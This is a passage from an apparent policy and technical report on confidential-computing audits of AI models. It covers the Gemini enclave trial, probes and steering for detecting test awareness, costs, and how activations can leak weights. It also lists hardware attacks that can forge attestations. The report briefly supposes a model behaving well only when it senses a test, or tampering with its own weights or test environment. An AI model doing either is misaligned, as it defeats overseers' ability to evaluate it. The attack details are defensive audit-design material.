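Readers learned almost nothing about how the model performed. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. AILuminate results are normally public, though, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for many systems, including a "Good" for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. The technical report omits the number of prompts, the length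 of the tests and their cost, so another auditor couldn't use it to plan a budget.

Because the score stayed private, the trial provides little evidence about whether a developer would let an auditor publish a bad result. There may have been good reasons to withhold the score, since a small sample can give a misleading grade and Google might not have agreed to a first trial that could embarrass it. AVERI took no payment for the work. MINT Research reports that it refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free API credits from several, including Google DeepMind.

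### How far AVERI had to trust Google

The enclave was supposed to protect AVERI's questions from Google. Its guarantee depends on the assumption that the cloud company and the chipmaker won't conspire against the user. That assumption is reasonable when a customer rents a machine from an unrelated company, but it was weaker in this trial because Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test.

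Trask and colleagues describe three weaknesses that increased AVERI's dependence on Google. One was that the allow-list covered only part of the code that runs Gemini. Gemini relied on Google's own versions of some functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders therefore couldn't inspect all of the code or confirm that it had no way to send the questions out.

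An auditor also has to trust Google's process for building the operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build uses private signing keys, so an auditor can't reproduce it.

Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the cloud company was checking itself.

None of this suggests that Google read the questions. It would have risked a scandal to improve a year-old model's score, which wasn't public. The technical report says that the method provides "cryptographic guarantees", but with these gaps AVERI was relying partly on Google's honesty, as it would have under an ordinary contract. The protection was stronger than a contract alone, because Google's engineers could have cheated only by planting something in the code or tampering with the attestation, whereas a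 promise not to keep logs can be broken by accident.

The 2024 rehearsal was more independent because neither Anthropic nor AISI controlled the machine. The rehearsal ran on Microsoft's cloud, and services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the enclave. Google could have done the same by using a competitor's cloud, but its weights would then have been on that competitor's computers, protected only by the enclave. If neither side trusts the other to run the machine, both have to trust a third company.

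### Leaked questions and selective scores

Isaac and colleagues note that a developer can accidentally expose a model to the test questions in advance. Trask and colleagues cite research that they say found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

They also cite a different kind of gaming, in which one developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the best score. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta, which did this before it released Llama 4. Hiding the questions would not prevent this, because a developer could test 27 versions in enclaves without seeing any questions and still announce only the best result. To catch it, auditors would need a public record of every run. *Attestable Audits* proposes publishing results in such a log, whereas the Google trial published none.

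It is hard to say how much the enclave improved on existing practice. Isaac and colleagues write that contracts and promises not to log data have "long kept external test prompts confidential". If so, the enclave mostly gives outsiders a better reason to believe that nothing leaked. Isaac and colleagues expect it to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or run by governments. This seems right, since a government might be unable to send classified questions to a company under any contract.

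### Lawyers and code reviewers

Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements, code review and human coordination are now the main obstacle to these audits, rather than computing. They say the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article about the H100, not from measurements in the trial. The 2024 report also quoted an outside figure of under 5%. A chipmaker's figure for its own product is a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't show how Gemini ran in this enclave. The next section covers measurements on GLM-5.1, an open model.

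The claim about lawyers and reviewers rests on little published evidence. The 2024 rehearsal produced a timing for only one call. For 2026, nobody has published the number of hours, the number of staff or the length of the negotiations. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering teams, which suggests that many people were involved. It seems very plausible that they cost more than renting one GPU, but a regulator couldn't tell from the published information whether such an audit takes two weeks or six months.

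Some of this work should get easier with practice. Once Google had adapted Gemini to run in an enclave, it presumably didn't have to start again for the second auditor. Trask and colleagues hope that standard tools will eventually reduce attestation to something like the browser padlock that participants asked for in 2024. But somebody would still have to read the developer's code, so a standard program that both sides had approved in advance would help more than a padlock.

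Governments could provide such standards. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. The two organizations plan to use PySyft to study how to run tests when the model, data or questions must stay confidential, and the work is meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement, dated 27 March 2026, sets no deadline. In June, NIST's news page listed the agreement but no results, and none seem to have appeared since.

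The agreement may also have less to do with dangerous abilities than its title suggests. NIST's examples are measuring effects on the workforce and productivity, where the hard part is usually getting companies' private data. CAISI's April evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't need an enclave to protect the weights, since DeepSeek had already published them.

### From a voluntary trial to a compulsory audit

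| | OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI (2024) | *Attestable Audits* (2025) | Google, AVERI and Singapore (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stand-in: GPT-2, public | Stand-in: Llama 3.1 8B, public and compressed | Real: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, closed but over a year old |
| Questions | Stand-in: five rows of a public dataset | Stand-in: three public tests | Real: unused AILuminate prompts and a private Singapore set |
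| Two sides with separate interests | Real, though neither had a secret at risk | Stand-in: one university team | Real |
| Enclave | Real: AMD processor and H100 | Real: Amazon's, without a GPU | Real: Intel processor and one H100 |
| Who ran the cloud | Microsoft, an outsider | Amazon, an outsider | Google, the developer |
| Secret code | None; the researcher saw the architecture | None | Real, but outsiders could not inspect all of it |
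| Published time or cost | 28 minutes 3 seconds | 1.84 tokens per second; $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | None |
| Published test result | None | Scores on all three tests | None |

The 2026 trial showed that a major developer can run a closed model in an enclave and let outsiders test it with questions the developer can't see. That makes it much harder to argue, at least for small models, that such audits exist only in papers and demonstrations.

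The enclave mainly benefited the auditors, since an ordinary API doesn't expose the developer's weights either. Neither AVERI nor Singapore asked for activations, training data or internal documents, which developers are more reluctant to show. The trial therefore supports the claim that the auditor's secrets and the developer's weights can both be kept safe during a question-and-answer test, but it doesn't address the rest of the trade-secret objection.

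Model size is another reason for caution. The H100 in the trial had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so the weights alone would need 13 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond that size and name clusters with encrypted connections as their next goal. Building these looks difficult but possible. However, the 2024 warning about timing leaks between GPUs applies to them, and neither trial tested such a cluster.

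The most capable models may also create problems that Flash-Lite didn't. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help, because it would halt if a model tampered with its own weights or test environment and the hash stopped matching. But the attestation they describe measures software as it loads, so the enclave would have to keep measuring while the model was running to detect later changes.

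Developers and auditors would behave differently if audits were compulsory. Google volunteered and could have refused if it disliked AVERI's terms. When some of Google's code proved too hard to open for inspection, AVERI had to accept this or lose the trial. A developer that wanted to delay a compulsory audit could give the same reason, and a regulator would struggle to tell whether it was true. The developer could also spend months arguing over the legal agreement, which is the slowest part even when both sides cooperate. An auditor acting under a law would need standard terms, a deadline, and a rule for code that nobody outside the company can inspect.

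Many questions would also need a different kind of test. MINT Research notes that Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. Such audits depend mostly on records and interviews, which testing a model with harmful prompts in an enclave can't replace. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that outsiders' access to AI companies produces useful results. The Gemini trial is an example of the difficulty, since AVERI got the access it wanted but the public still doesn't know how the model did.

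A second trial could settle much more if it used a current flagship model, ran on a cloud the developer didn't own, and published both the score and the hours lawyers and engineers spent on the trial. Ideally, it would also let the auditor examine more than the model's answers.

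## Inspecting a model's internals without exporting its weights

The enclave trials so far covered only questions and answers. An auditor looking for a concealed objective, or for test awareness that doesn't appear in the model's output, needs to examine activations while the model runs. The auditor can do this inside an enclave too, but activations can reveal the weights, so someone has to control what leaves the enclave.

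*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a way for auditors to inspect a model's internals without exporting its weights. The design comes from work at Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, and develops ideas that Tlaie and Farrell set out a year earlier. It equips an ordinary enclave with an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", through which the auditor's program requests measurements of the model's internals. It also adds an output-control pipeline, which checks results before they leave the enclave. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production use, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

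### Four ways to look inside

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists four functions that the interface would offer. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting and supplied the platform for Pour Demain's tests, so they have an interest in the results.

The first function, activation capture, reads the activations at a chosen point in the model. Auditors usually feed these into a probe, a simple formula that turns a long list of activations into one score:

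*s* = *v* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations for one token, *v* is a list of numbers of the same length, learned from labelled examples, and *b* is a constant. For example, an auditor could train a probe on passages from safety tests and from ordinary conversations, and then use it to measure how strongly the model seems to treat a new prompt as a test.

Representation steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The auditor picks a direction *v* that stands for some concept and adds a multiple of it, *c*, as the model runs:

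*a*<sub>new</sub> = *a* + *c* · *v*

A negative *c* weakens the concept. If a model behaves well in a test but badly once the auditor has weakened its sense of being tested, it probably behaved well only because it sensed the test. Apollo Research cites the steering experiments on Mythos Preview as a precedent for this kind of test.

Expert-routing analysis applies to models that contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. If a developer says it has removed dangerous biological knowledge from a model, but questions on that subject still go to experts that other questions rarely reach, the knowledge may still be there. Input gradients show which parts of a prompt most influence an answer.

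Fine-tuning isn't on the list, although it has the best record of exposing hidden abilities. An enclave could probably run it, judging by the training measurements below, but the developer would have to let an auditor change a copy of its model.

### What people have built

Software for two of the four functions already exists. The UK's AI Security Institute published vllm-lens, an add-on for vLLM, a popular program for running language models. According to *vLLM-Lens*, a forum post about the tool, the user attaches an instruction to an ordinary request, such as "return activations" or "apply a steering direction". The add-on then inserts small pieces of code, called hooks, into the model. Because vLLM processes tokens from several requests together, the add-on must also track which tokens belong to which experiment.

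The project's download page, *vLLM-lens*, lists probes, steering and "activation oracles" (models trained to describe another model's activations in words). Other kinds of hook require changes to the source code. Computing gradients would probably require more than that, because it involves a backward pass through the layers, and a program built to serve answers only runs the model forwards.

Pour Demain ran vllm-lens in an enclave on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma say the test also demonstrated the design's access controls. It partly answers the doubt about model size left by the Gemini trial. However, GLM-5.1 has no secret weights to protect, and no developer took part as the party being audited.

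| Part of the design | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Commercial hardware, tested with a 744-billion-parameter open model | A test with a large closed model |
| Activation capture and steering | vllm-lens, tested in an enclave | A standard interface that developers accept |
| Expert-routing analysis and input gradients | A design | Published evidence of a working version |
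| Output control | A demonstration of access controls | Evidence that it stops a determined thief |
| Hosting | Three proposed arrangements | A pilot facility |

### What it costs to look inside

OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the announcement of an event it organised with Pour Demain, reports that the enclave adds 5–7% to running time during ordinary use of a 744-billion-parameter model. McCann-Sayles and Verma report an increase of 33–38% with vllm-lens attached.

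The difference comes from how a GPU gets its instructions. The computer's main processor (the CPU) sends the GPU one operation at a time, and generating a single token takes hundreds of operations. To save time, vLLM normally uses a feature called CUDA Graphs to record the whole sequence once and replay it with one command. But the hooks in vllm-lens are Python code that has to run as each layer runs, and a replay skips them. The tool therefore turns recording off, and the CPU sends operations one at a time again.

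Each of those messages takes longer inside an enclave. Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the GPU can't read the CPU's protected memory directly, so the system has to encrypt everything that passes between them and move it through a shared staging area, the "bounce buffer". Once the data reaches the GPU, the arithmetic runs at almost normal speed. But on chips of the H200's generation, sending a command takes about twice as long as it would without an enclave. This delay occurs a few times per token with recording on and hundreds of times with it off.

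To separate the effects, McCann-Sayles and Verma also ran vLLM with recording off and no tool attached. Their times in seconds seem to come from another configuration, which they don't name, so the last column gives the percentages for GLM-5.1.

| Set-up | No enclave | Enclave | Added by the enclave | Added on GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
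| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Recording off, vllm-lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The hooks add very little overhead. Nearly all of the extra enclave overhead appears when recording is turned off, even without the tool. Verma and Drean found a similar result in separate tests, where turning recording off added 25–35 percentage points to the enclave's overhead.

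The table also shows that vllm-lens itself slows the run much more than encryption does. Without an enclave, a run with the tool takes 3.5 times as long as a normal run (1.567 seconds against 0.445). With an enclave, it takes 4.9 times as long. At those rates, a job that normally takes ten hours would take about 35 hours with vllm-lens and 49 hours with vllm-lens in an enclave. An auditor who budgeted for only 38% more than the normal running time would run out of money long before the job finished.

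Better software could recover much of this. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning recording off only for the layers that the auditor is examining. Auditors can also run many prompts at once, which spreads the delay from each command across them. When Verma and Drean ran the open model Kimi K2.6 on eight newer Blackwell GPUs, the enclave added 118% to the time per token for a single short request, but 49% for 32 long ones. Running prompts together suits a fixed list of test questions but not an investigation in which each question depends on the last answer, so the enclave would slow such an investigation more.

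The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send one another, which the H200's generation doesn't do, but Verma and Drean found that enclaves slowed them down more than the H200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), however, reports a slowdown of under 1% for a single GPU with recording on and specially patched software, and confirms that the GPU's own arithmetic is almost unaffected. An auditor using today's vllm-lens would not get the under-1% figure, because the tool turns recording off.

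The slowdown from training in an enclave also looks tolerable. Verma and Drean measured an 18–21% loss of speed when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights on eight GPUs, and 30–32% for LoRA, a less demanding method that trains only a small set of added weights. In the Blackwell benchmark, the loss was 10–13% for training on eight GPUs. Even the highest of these estimates would be a weak reason to refuse an audit.

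### How activations give away weights

Some school algebra shows why RUSI's access matrix rates reading a model's internals as a high risk for theft. Most of a model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights. Take a tiny layer with two weights and one output:

*y* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>

An auditor who sees that the inputs (1, 2) give 13 and the inputs (2, 1) give 11 has two equations with two unknowns, and can work out that the weights are 3 and 5.

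A layer that takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 4,096 works the same way. Its table *W* has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. Suppose the auditor records the layer's inputs for 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words of text) as the columns of a table *X*, and its outputs as the columns of a table *Y*. Then

*Y* = *W* · *X*, so *W* = *Y* · *X*<sup>−1</sup>

This works if the inputs are independent, meaning that no token's inputs are a weighted sum of the others'. *X* and *Y* each contain 16.8 million numbers, so at two bytes a number they come to about 67 MB together, only twice the size of the weights. The result would be slightly off, because a two-byte number is accurate to only two or three digits and solving the equations magnifies the errors. The auditor could improve it by recording more tokens.

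A real audit wouldn't necessarily expose this much. vllm-lens lets auditors read the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model passes to the next. Between two such readings, the model performs several operations, some of which aren't simple multiplications, so the algebra no longer works. An interface that let auditors read any point in the model would be more dangerous.

An auditor can learn more about the weights by combining functions. The attack on logits described earlier recovered a model's final layer only up to an unknown table of numbers, but an auditor who also had the activations going into that layer could determine the table. Steering lets an auditor add 1 to a single input and see how the outputs change, which reveals one column of *W* directly. Gradients can reveal even more. In the tiny layer above, the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs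 is (3, 5), which are the weights themselves. In a large model, the gradients blend many layers together, so the weights are much harder to extract. A developer should therefore judge the risk of all the functions an auditor receives together, since each might look harmless alone.

Suppose the auditor's probe runs inside the enclave and only its scores leave. At four bytes each, 10,000 scores take 40 KB, about 1,700 times less than the 67 MB of raw activations. Even if a malicious program replaced every score with stolen weights, it could export only 20,000 of them, or about 0.1% of this one layer. The analysis should therefore run inside the enclave, and only summaries should leave.

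An auditor could still combine summaries to recover the activations, since the scores from 4,096 different probes on the same token would be enough to solve for all of that token's activations. Rebuilding *X* and *Y* this way would take 33.6 million scores, or about 3,400 runs of 10,000 scores each. An honest audit is unlikely to need that many, so the developer could reasonably insist on a limit for the whole audit as well as for each run.

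### What may leave the enclave

An audit of test awareness might need to export only a few hundred bytes. The auditor would train the probe inside the enclave, because one trained on an open model would be unlikely to work on a different model's activations. The auditor would then run the test with and without steering, and export the rate of bad behaviour in each case, the number of prompts, and the probe's accuracy on examples it hadn't seen. Output controls hinder exploratory work most, because an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for will want to see odd individual cases, which means exporting more.

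A cap on output size is the easiest control to enforce. It limits the leak whatever the auditor's program does, so the developer doesn't have to understand the program to be sure of the limit. Rounding the results reduces the leak further. If 10,000 scores between 0 and 1 are rounded to two decimal places, each can take only 101 values, and together they carry about 8 KB of information instead of 40 KB. The drawback is that the auditor has to decide in advance which results are worth the space, and may have to come back for more if the first ones are puzzling.

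Aggregation means releasing only averages or counts over many prompts. This hides individual activations well, but it can also hide what the auditor is looking for. Suppose 9,999 prompts score 0.1 on a probe for deception and one scores 1.0. The average is 0.10009, barely different from what it would be if every prompt scored 0.1. The auditor should ask for a count of scores above some threshold, which would reveal the one case without disclosing anything else about it. The developer has to watch for overlapping requests, because an auditor who gets the average for 1,000 prompts and then for 999 of them can calculate the remaining score.

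The system could also add random noise with standard deviation σ to each score. Averaging *n* scores reduces the noise to σ/√*n*. With σ = 0.1, a single score becomes unreliable, but an average over 10,000 is still accurate to about 0.001. The noise hinders someone trying to solve for the weights much more than an auditor measuring averages, because solving for the weights magnifies small errors. But it also makes results on rare cases hard to trust and gives a developer an excuse to dispute a result it dislikes. The noise stops protecting the weights if the auditor can repeat the same request and average the answers, so the system should return the same noisy answer each time.

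Human reviewers can catch things that no rule anticipated. They are hard to replace when the output is text, because an activation oracle, for instance, might describe a secret training method in one sentence. But reviewers are slow, and they are poor at spotting data hidden in the last digits of a table of numbers, whereas rounding removes such data. If the reviewer works for the developer, the developer sees the findings before the auditor does and can delay them. A neutral reviewer would avoid that, though few people with the necessary skills have no stake in the outcome.

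A sensible combination would be to release rounded counts and averages automatically, up to a fixed total, and send only text and individual cases to a neutral reviewer. An auditor would then get routine results within minutes and argue only about the exceptions.

These controls do little to protect what Apollo calls concentrated secrets. The width of a layer, for example, takes up less than two bytes, so no workable size cap would keep it from getting out. The auditor's program may need an outline of the architecture anyway, as with NNsight. Trask and colleagues plan to work on software that hides the architecture by taking the auditor's instructions first and carrying them out later. The auditor might then ask for activations "halfway through the model" without learning how many layers that means. Until such software works, a developer that objects to revealing its architecture has a better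 case than one that objects to losing its weights.

### Who runs the machine

The ICML design includes three hosting arrangements that distribute trust differently, in the hope that more developers will accept one. Every party that could run the machine has drawbacks as a host.

If the developer hosts the enclave, the weights never leave its premises. This is the easiest arrangement for a developer to accept, but the auditor depends on hardware that the developer controls, much as AVERI depended on Google. An outside company is a more neutral host, and Pour Demain used one for GLM-5.1, but the developer of a closed model would have to send that company the encrypted weights. A public body or the auditor could also host the enclave. This would best protect the audit from interference by the developer, but it would put a very valuable model in a building that may be much less secure than the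 developer's own.

A developer could host the machine on its premises while an independent body decided which outputs could leave it. The developer would keep physical custody of its weights but couldn't censor the findings, which seems a fair exchange.

Nobody has yet tried any of this with a closed model. The ICML paper calls for a small pilot facility, and OpenMined and Pour Demain put a proposal for a European pilot on the programme of their November 2026 event in Brussels, with staff from the EU's AI Office on the panel. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who did the research at Pour Demain, has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September, so the design may well run on the same software as the Gemini trial. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes starting with voluntary pilots like this one and making audits compulsory once they prove feasible.

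The published results for GLM-5.1 are about speed. Developers would learn more from a pilot whose organizers also hired a team to try to steal the weights through the approved outputs, and published how much the team got.

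## Ways an enclave audit can fail

An enclave audit can leak the developer's weights, leak the auditor's questions, or produce a misleading result. A misleading result is the hardest of these failures to detect because the audit's records can look perfect.

| What goes wrong | Who is harmed | How it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | The developer | The weights appear online, or a rival's model behaves almost identically |
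| The developer reads the questions | The auditor, and anyone who relies on later tests | Later models do much better on the old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty |
| Someone forges the attestation or the result | Everyone who relies on the audit | Another auditor repeats the test on a different machine and gets a different answer |
| Approved software has a flaw | Either side | The supplier publishes a fix, perhaps months later |
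| Timing reveals how the test is going | Usually the auditor | Probably never |
| The developer deploys a different model | Customers and the public | The live service behaves differently from the audited model |

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that defeated enclaves using cheap equipment and physical access to the server. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed one of them, Battering RAM, which uses a device costing less than €50. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and that the weakness is hard to fix because it lies in the hardware's design. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, at $50 to $1,000.

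Both of those attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but the third, TEE.fail, works on current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it extracted secret signing keys even from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can sign a false attestation that looks genuine. SecurityWeek explains that Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the main processor's enclave, so the attack undermines GPU attestation too. The researchers could run AI programs with no protection and still pass the checks. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) quotes a description of the attack as taking three minutes, though the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

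Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised that enclaves would withstand physical attacks, and their technical documents do exclude such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announces no fix for Battering RAM for the same reason. But companies sell enclaves as protection from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the server.

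In a successor paper, *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues list $159 worth of parts and say that an attacker who controls the server's software needs only one short visit to the server. On Intel's TDX, they read the memory of a protected virtual machine. They also forged the attestation of another virtual machine, which they controlled, so that it passed as an approved one. TDX has a stronger optional mode that prevents the reading but not the forgery, and the forgery alone might be enough for a dishonest audit host.

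Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, an attack researchers disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious host read and change the memory of AMD enclaves and forge their attestations using only software. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* describes three more attacks on AMD's enclaves.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Equipment | What failed |
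|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access | Under €50 | Memory protection in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access | Up to $1,000 | Secrecy of data in Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Brief physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Signing keys in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP; Nvidia GPU attestation |
| DDRop (September 2026) | One short visit and control of the server's software | $159 | Memory protection in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP; TDX attestation |
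| StackWarp (January 2026) | Control of the server's software | None | Integrity of programs in AMD SEV-SNP |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the server's software | None | Memory protection and attestation in AMD SEV-SNP |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the server's software | None | Secrecy of data in AMD SEV-SNP |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the server's software and BIOS (start-up program) | None | Memory protection and attestation in AMD SEV-SNP |

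Manufacturers can usually patch the software attacks, but patches take time to reach servers. AMD's fix for Mior is dated 12 August, but the company did not plan to send the full firmware to server makers until December, a month after the attack became public. An auditor using an AMD machine now should check for that update.

Outsiders know less about GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study, describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes an attack in which someone sharing a machine steals cryptographic keys from GPU memory. The attack didn't target an enclave, but it is a good reason to keep other customers off the machine during an audit.

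### What the French agency advises

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, covers four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain.

Enclaves add useful protection against other customers. They are the only hardware protection on the market against administrators, but ANSSI judges them "not secure enough to protect data integrity and confidentiality against a hostile administrator" who mounts a targeted attack. Manufacturers do not promise any protection against the last two kinds of attacker. The agency also found no standard security certification that covers this use of enclaves.

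ANSSI advises anyone who thinks a cloud company might be hostile to choose one they trust, or to use and guard their own hardware. A company protecting its own data can follow this advice. In an audit, however, two parties have secrets in the same machine, and if one party guards it, the other has to trust that party.

### Who holds the machine

If the developer hosts the enclave, it already has the weights, so a physical attack mainly threatens the secrecy of the auditor's questions and the accuracy of the result. The developer could start a virtual machine that falsely passes as the approved one, read the questions as they arrive, and answer them with a safer model. The auditor would still see a valid attestation with the expected measurement.

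If the auditor hosts the enclave, the model's weights could be stolen. A dishonest employee or a burglar might need only brief physical access to the machine, and the developer can't recall the weights afterwards. Trask and colleagues say the host can only switch the enclave off. That fits a host who rents the machine from a third party, but one who owns the machine can physically open it.

| Host | Who can reach the hardware | What a physical attack threatens most | What would help |
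|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer's staff | The questions and the truth of the result | The auditor inspects and seals the server, and repeats some tests elsewhere |
| Auditor | The auditor's staff, or intruders | The weights, and any secret code | Vetted staff, a guarded room, and the developer's right to inspect it |
| Neutral cloud | Cloud technicians and contractors | The weights and the questions | A machine reserved for the audit, and a host with no stake in the developer or its rivals |
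| Government | Officials and contractors | The weights, and an independent auditor's questions | Legal limits on the state's use of them, and secure government premises |

A neutral cloud provider has the least reason to falsify a result, but few providers are neutral. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the three major providers of enclaves. All three develop AI models, and each has invested in at least one other leading developer. A government host may guard a building better than anyone, but a developer may fear that the government wants the weights. A private host doesn't remove that worry, because authorities could compel it to give them physical access, as De Meulemeester and colleagues point out.

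A physical attack therefore does the most damage to the audit when the machine is on the developer's own premises, which is the arrangement developers would probably accept most readily. As a practical compromise, the server could stay there in a locked cage that opens only when both sides are present, with cameras that both can watch. The auditor should choose the server or inspect it first, since someone could tamper with it before it arrives.

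The auditor also has to be sure that they are connected to that server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, on attacks that divert a connection to another machine. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show where it is running, so a user can check a genuine enclave but encrypt data for a compromised one. Including the enclave's public key in its report is meant to prevent this, but the researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and all failed.

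However, attestation reports contain an identifier for the chip. An auditor could record it while inspecting the server and later refuse reports from any other chip. This would stop an attacker from using a key stolen from a different server, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had compromised the inspected server.

### Flaws in approved software

Both sides can approve a program that has a flaw neither has noticed. Ordinary operating systems are designed on the assumption that data from the disk and network card is reliable. In an enclave, those devices belong to the host, which may be the attacker, so the software has to handle everything they send as potentially malicious. ANSSI reports that researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves whose software relied on data from the host.

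Even careful reviewers may not be able to see all the code. ANSSI found that customers of current cloud services couldn't verify every step of a protected virtual machine's start-up. The cloud company supplies the first software to run and often doesn't let customers review it. The host can also load more code after start-up, and the original measurement doesn't cover that code unless the approved software checks it.

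These flaws usually become known when someone publishes a fix. Gloria Z argues that users should then immediately treat machines running the older version as insecure. An audit's signed record should list the version of every layer, so that readers can later tell whether the flaw was present. The auditor can rerun a doubtful test, but if the flaw might have exposed the weights, the developer cannot undo the exposure.

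### What timing reveals in a cluster

Encryption hides data but not how long a computer takes to process it. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a timing leak between GPUs through their host computer's shared memory system. Refusals are often much shorter than full answers, so a host that could time a model's work precisely enough might be able to tell the two apart.

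This wouldn't reveal the questions, but in many safety tests the refusal rate is the main result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an observer could classify both kinds of answer correctly 95% of the time, and that the model refuses a proportion *r* of the questions. The observer would count refusals at a rate of

0.95*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*) = 0.05 + 0.9*r*

A count of 86% would therefore suggest a true rate of about 90%. A developer that hosted the audit and could measure this accurately would learn how its model was scoring before the auditor told it, and might be tempted to switch the machine off. Reserving the whole server for the audit would prevent other customers from measuring it, but not the host.

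There may be other leaks of this kind. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that a language model accesses memory in a regular pattern as it writes each token, and that nobody has systematically studied what those patterns reveal about models in enclaves. *TDXRay* (2026) introduces a tool for studying what hosts can observe in Intel's enclaves, and finds that most deployments don't try to stop such leaks. AMD's response, also titled *TDXRay*, calls these leaks known and out of scope. It recommends that software developers use algorithms whose running time doesn't depend on secret data. That is standard practice for short cryptographic programs, but it would be wasteful for a language model, which would have to spend as long on a one-line refusal as on a long essay.

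Attestation is also incomplete for clusters of GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send one another, but the host manages the switches that connect them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) finds that a customer can't yet use attestation to verify the switches' control software or routing. An auditor can confirm that each GPU is in its protected mode, but has to trust the host about how the GPUs are connected. The Gemini trial avoided this problem by using a single GPU.

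### If the chipmaker helps the host

An enclave can't protect an auditor if the chipmaker and the host conspire. Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify a key can produce a valid report for any software, without having the chip. The auditor couldn't tell that report from a real one.

For a commercial audit, this risk seems small, because Intel would endanger its reputation with every customer to help one developer pass a test. The risk is greater if a government has a strong interest in the outcome, because ANSSI includes in this category attackers with the power to coerce suppliers. The assumption is also weaker when a developer designs its own AI chips, as Google does. An audit on those chips in Google's cloud would make Google the developer, the host and one of the chipmakers. In the Gemini trial, the chips came from Intel and Nvidia, although Google's own services verified the attestation.

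Requiring signatures from two manufacturers in different countries would make collusion harder. Pairing one company's main processor with another's GPU doesn't fully achieve this, because TEE.fail showed that a break in the processor's enclave can carry over to the GPU.

### Testing one model and deploying another

Even if the enclave works perfectly, it proves only which model the auditor tested. Customers may be using another model, and the developer's staff may be using a third. Model substitution can happen without dishonesty, for example when a developer compresses a model to save money or updates it a week after the audit. Either change could alter the model's behaviour.

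The simplest remedy is for the developer to publish a hash of the audited weights, so that an inspector who later gains access to the deployed weights can check that they match. Customers can't check this themselves because they never see the weights. The hash also changes completely if a single weight changes, so a harmless update looks the same as a new model. But it doesn't change if the developer removes a safety filter or rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

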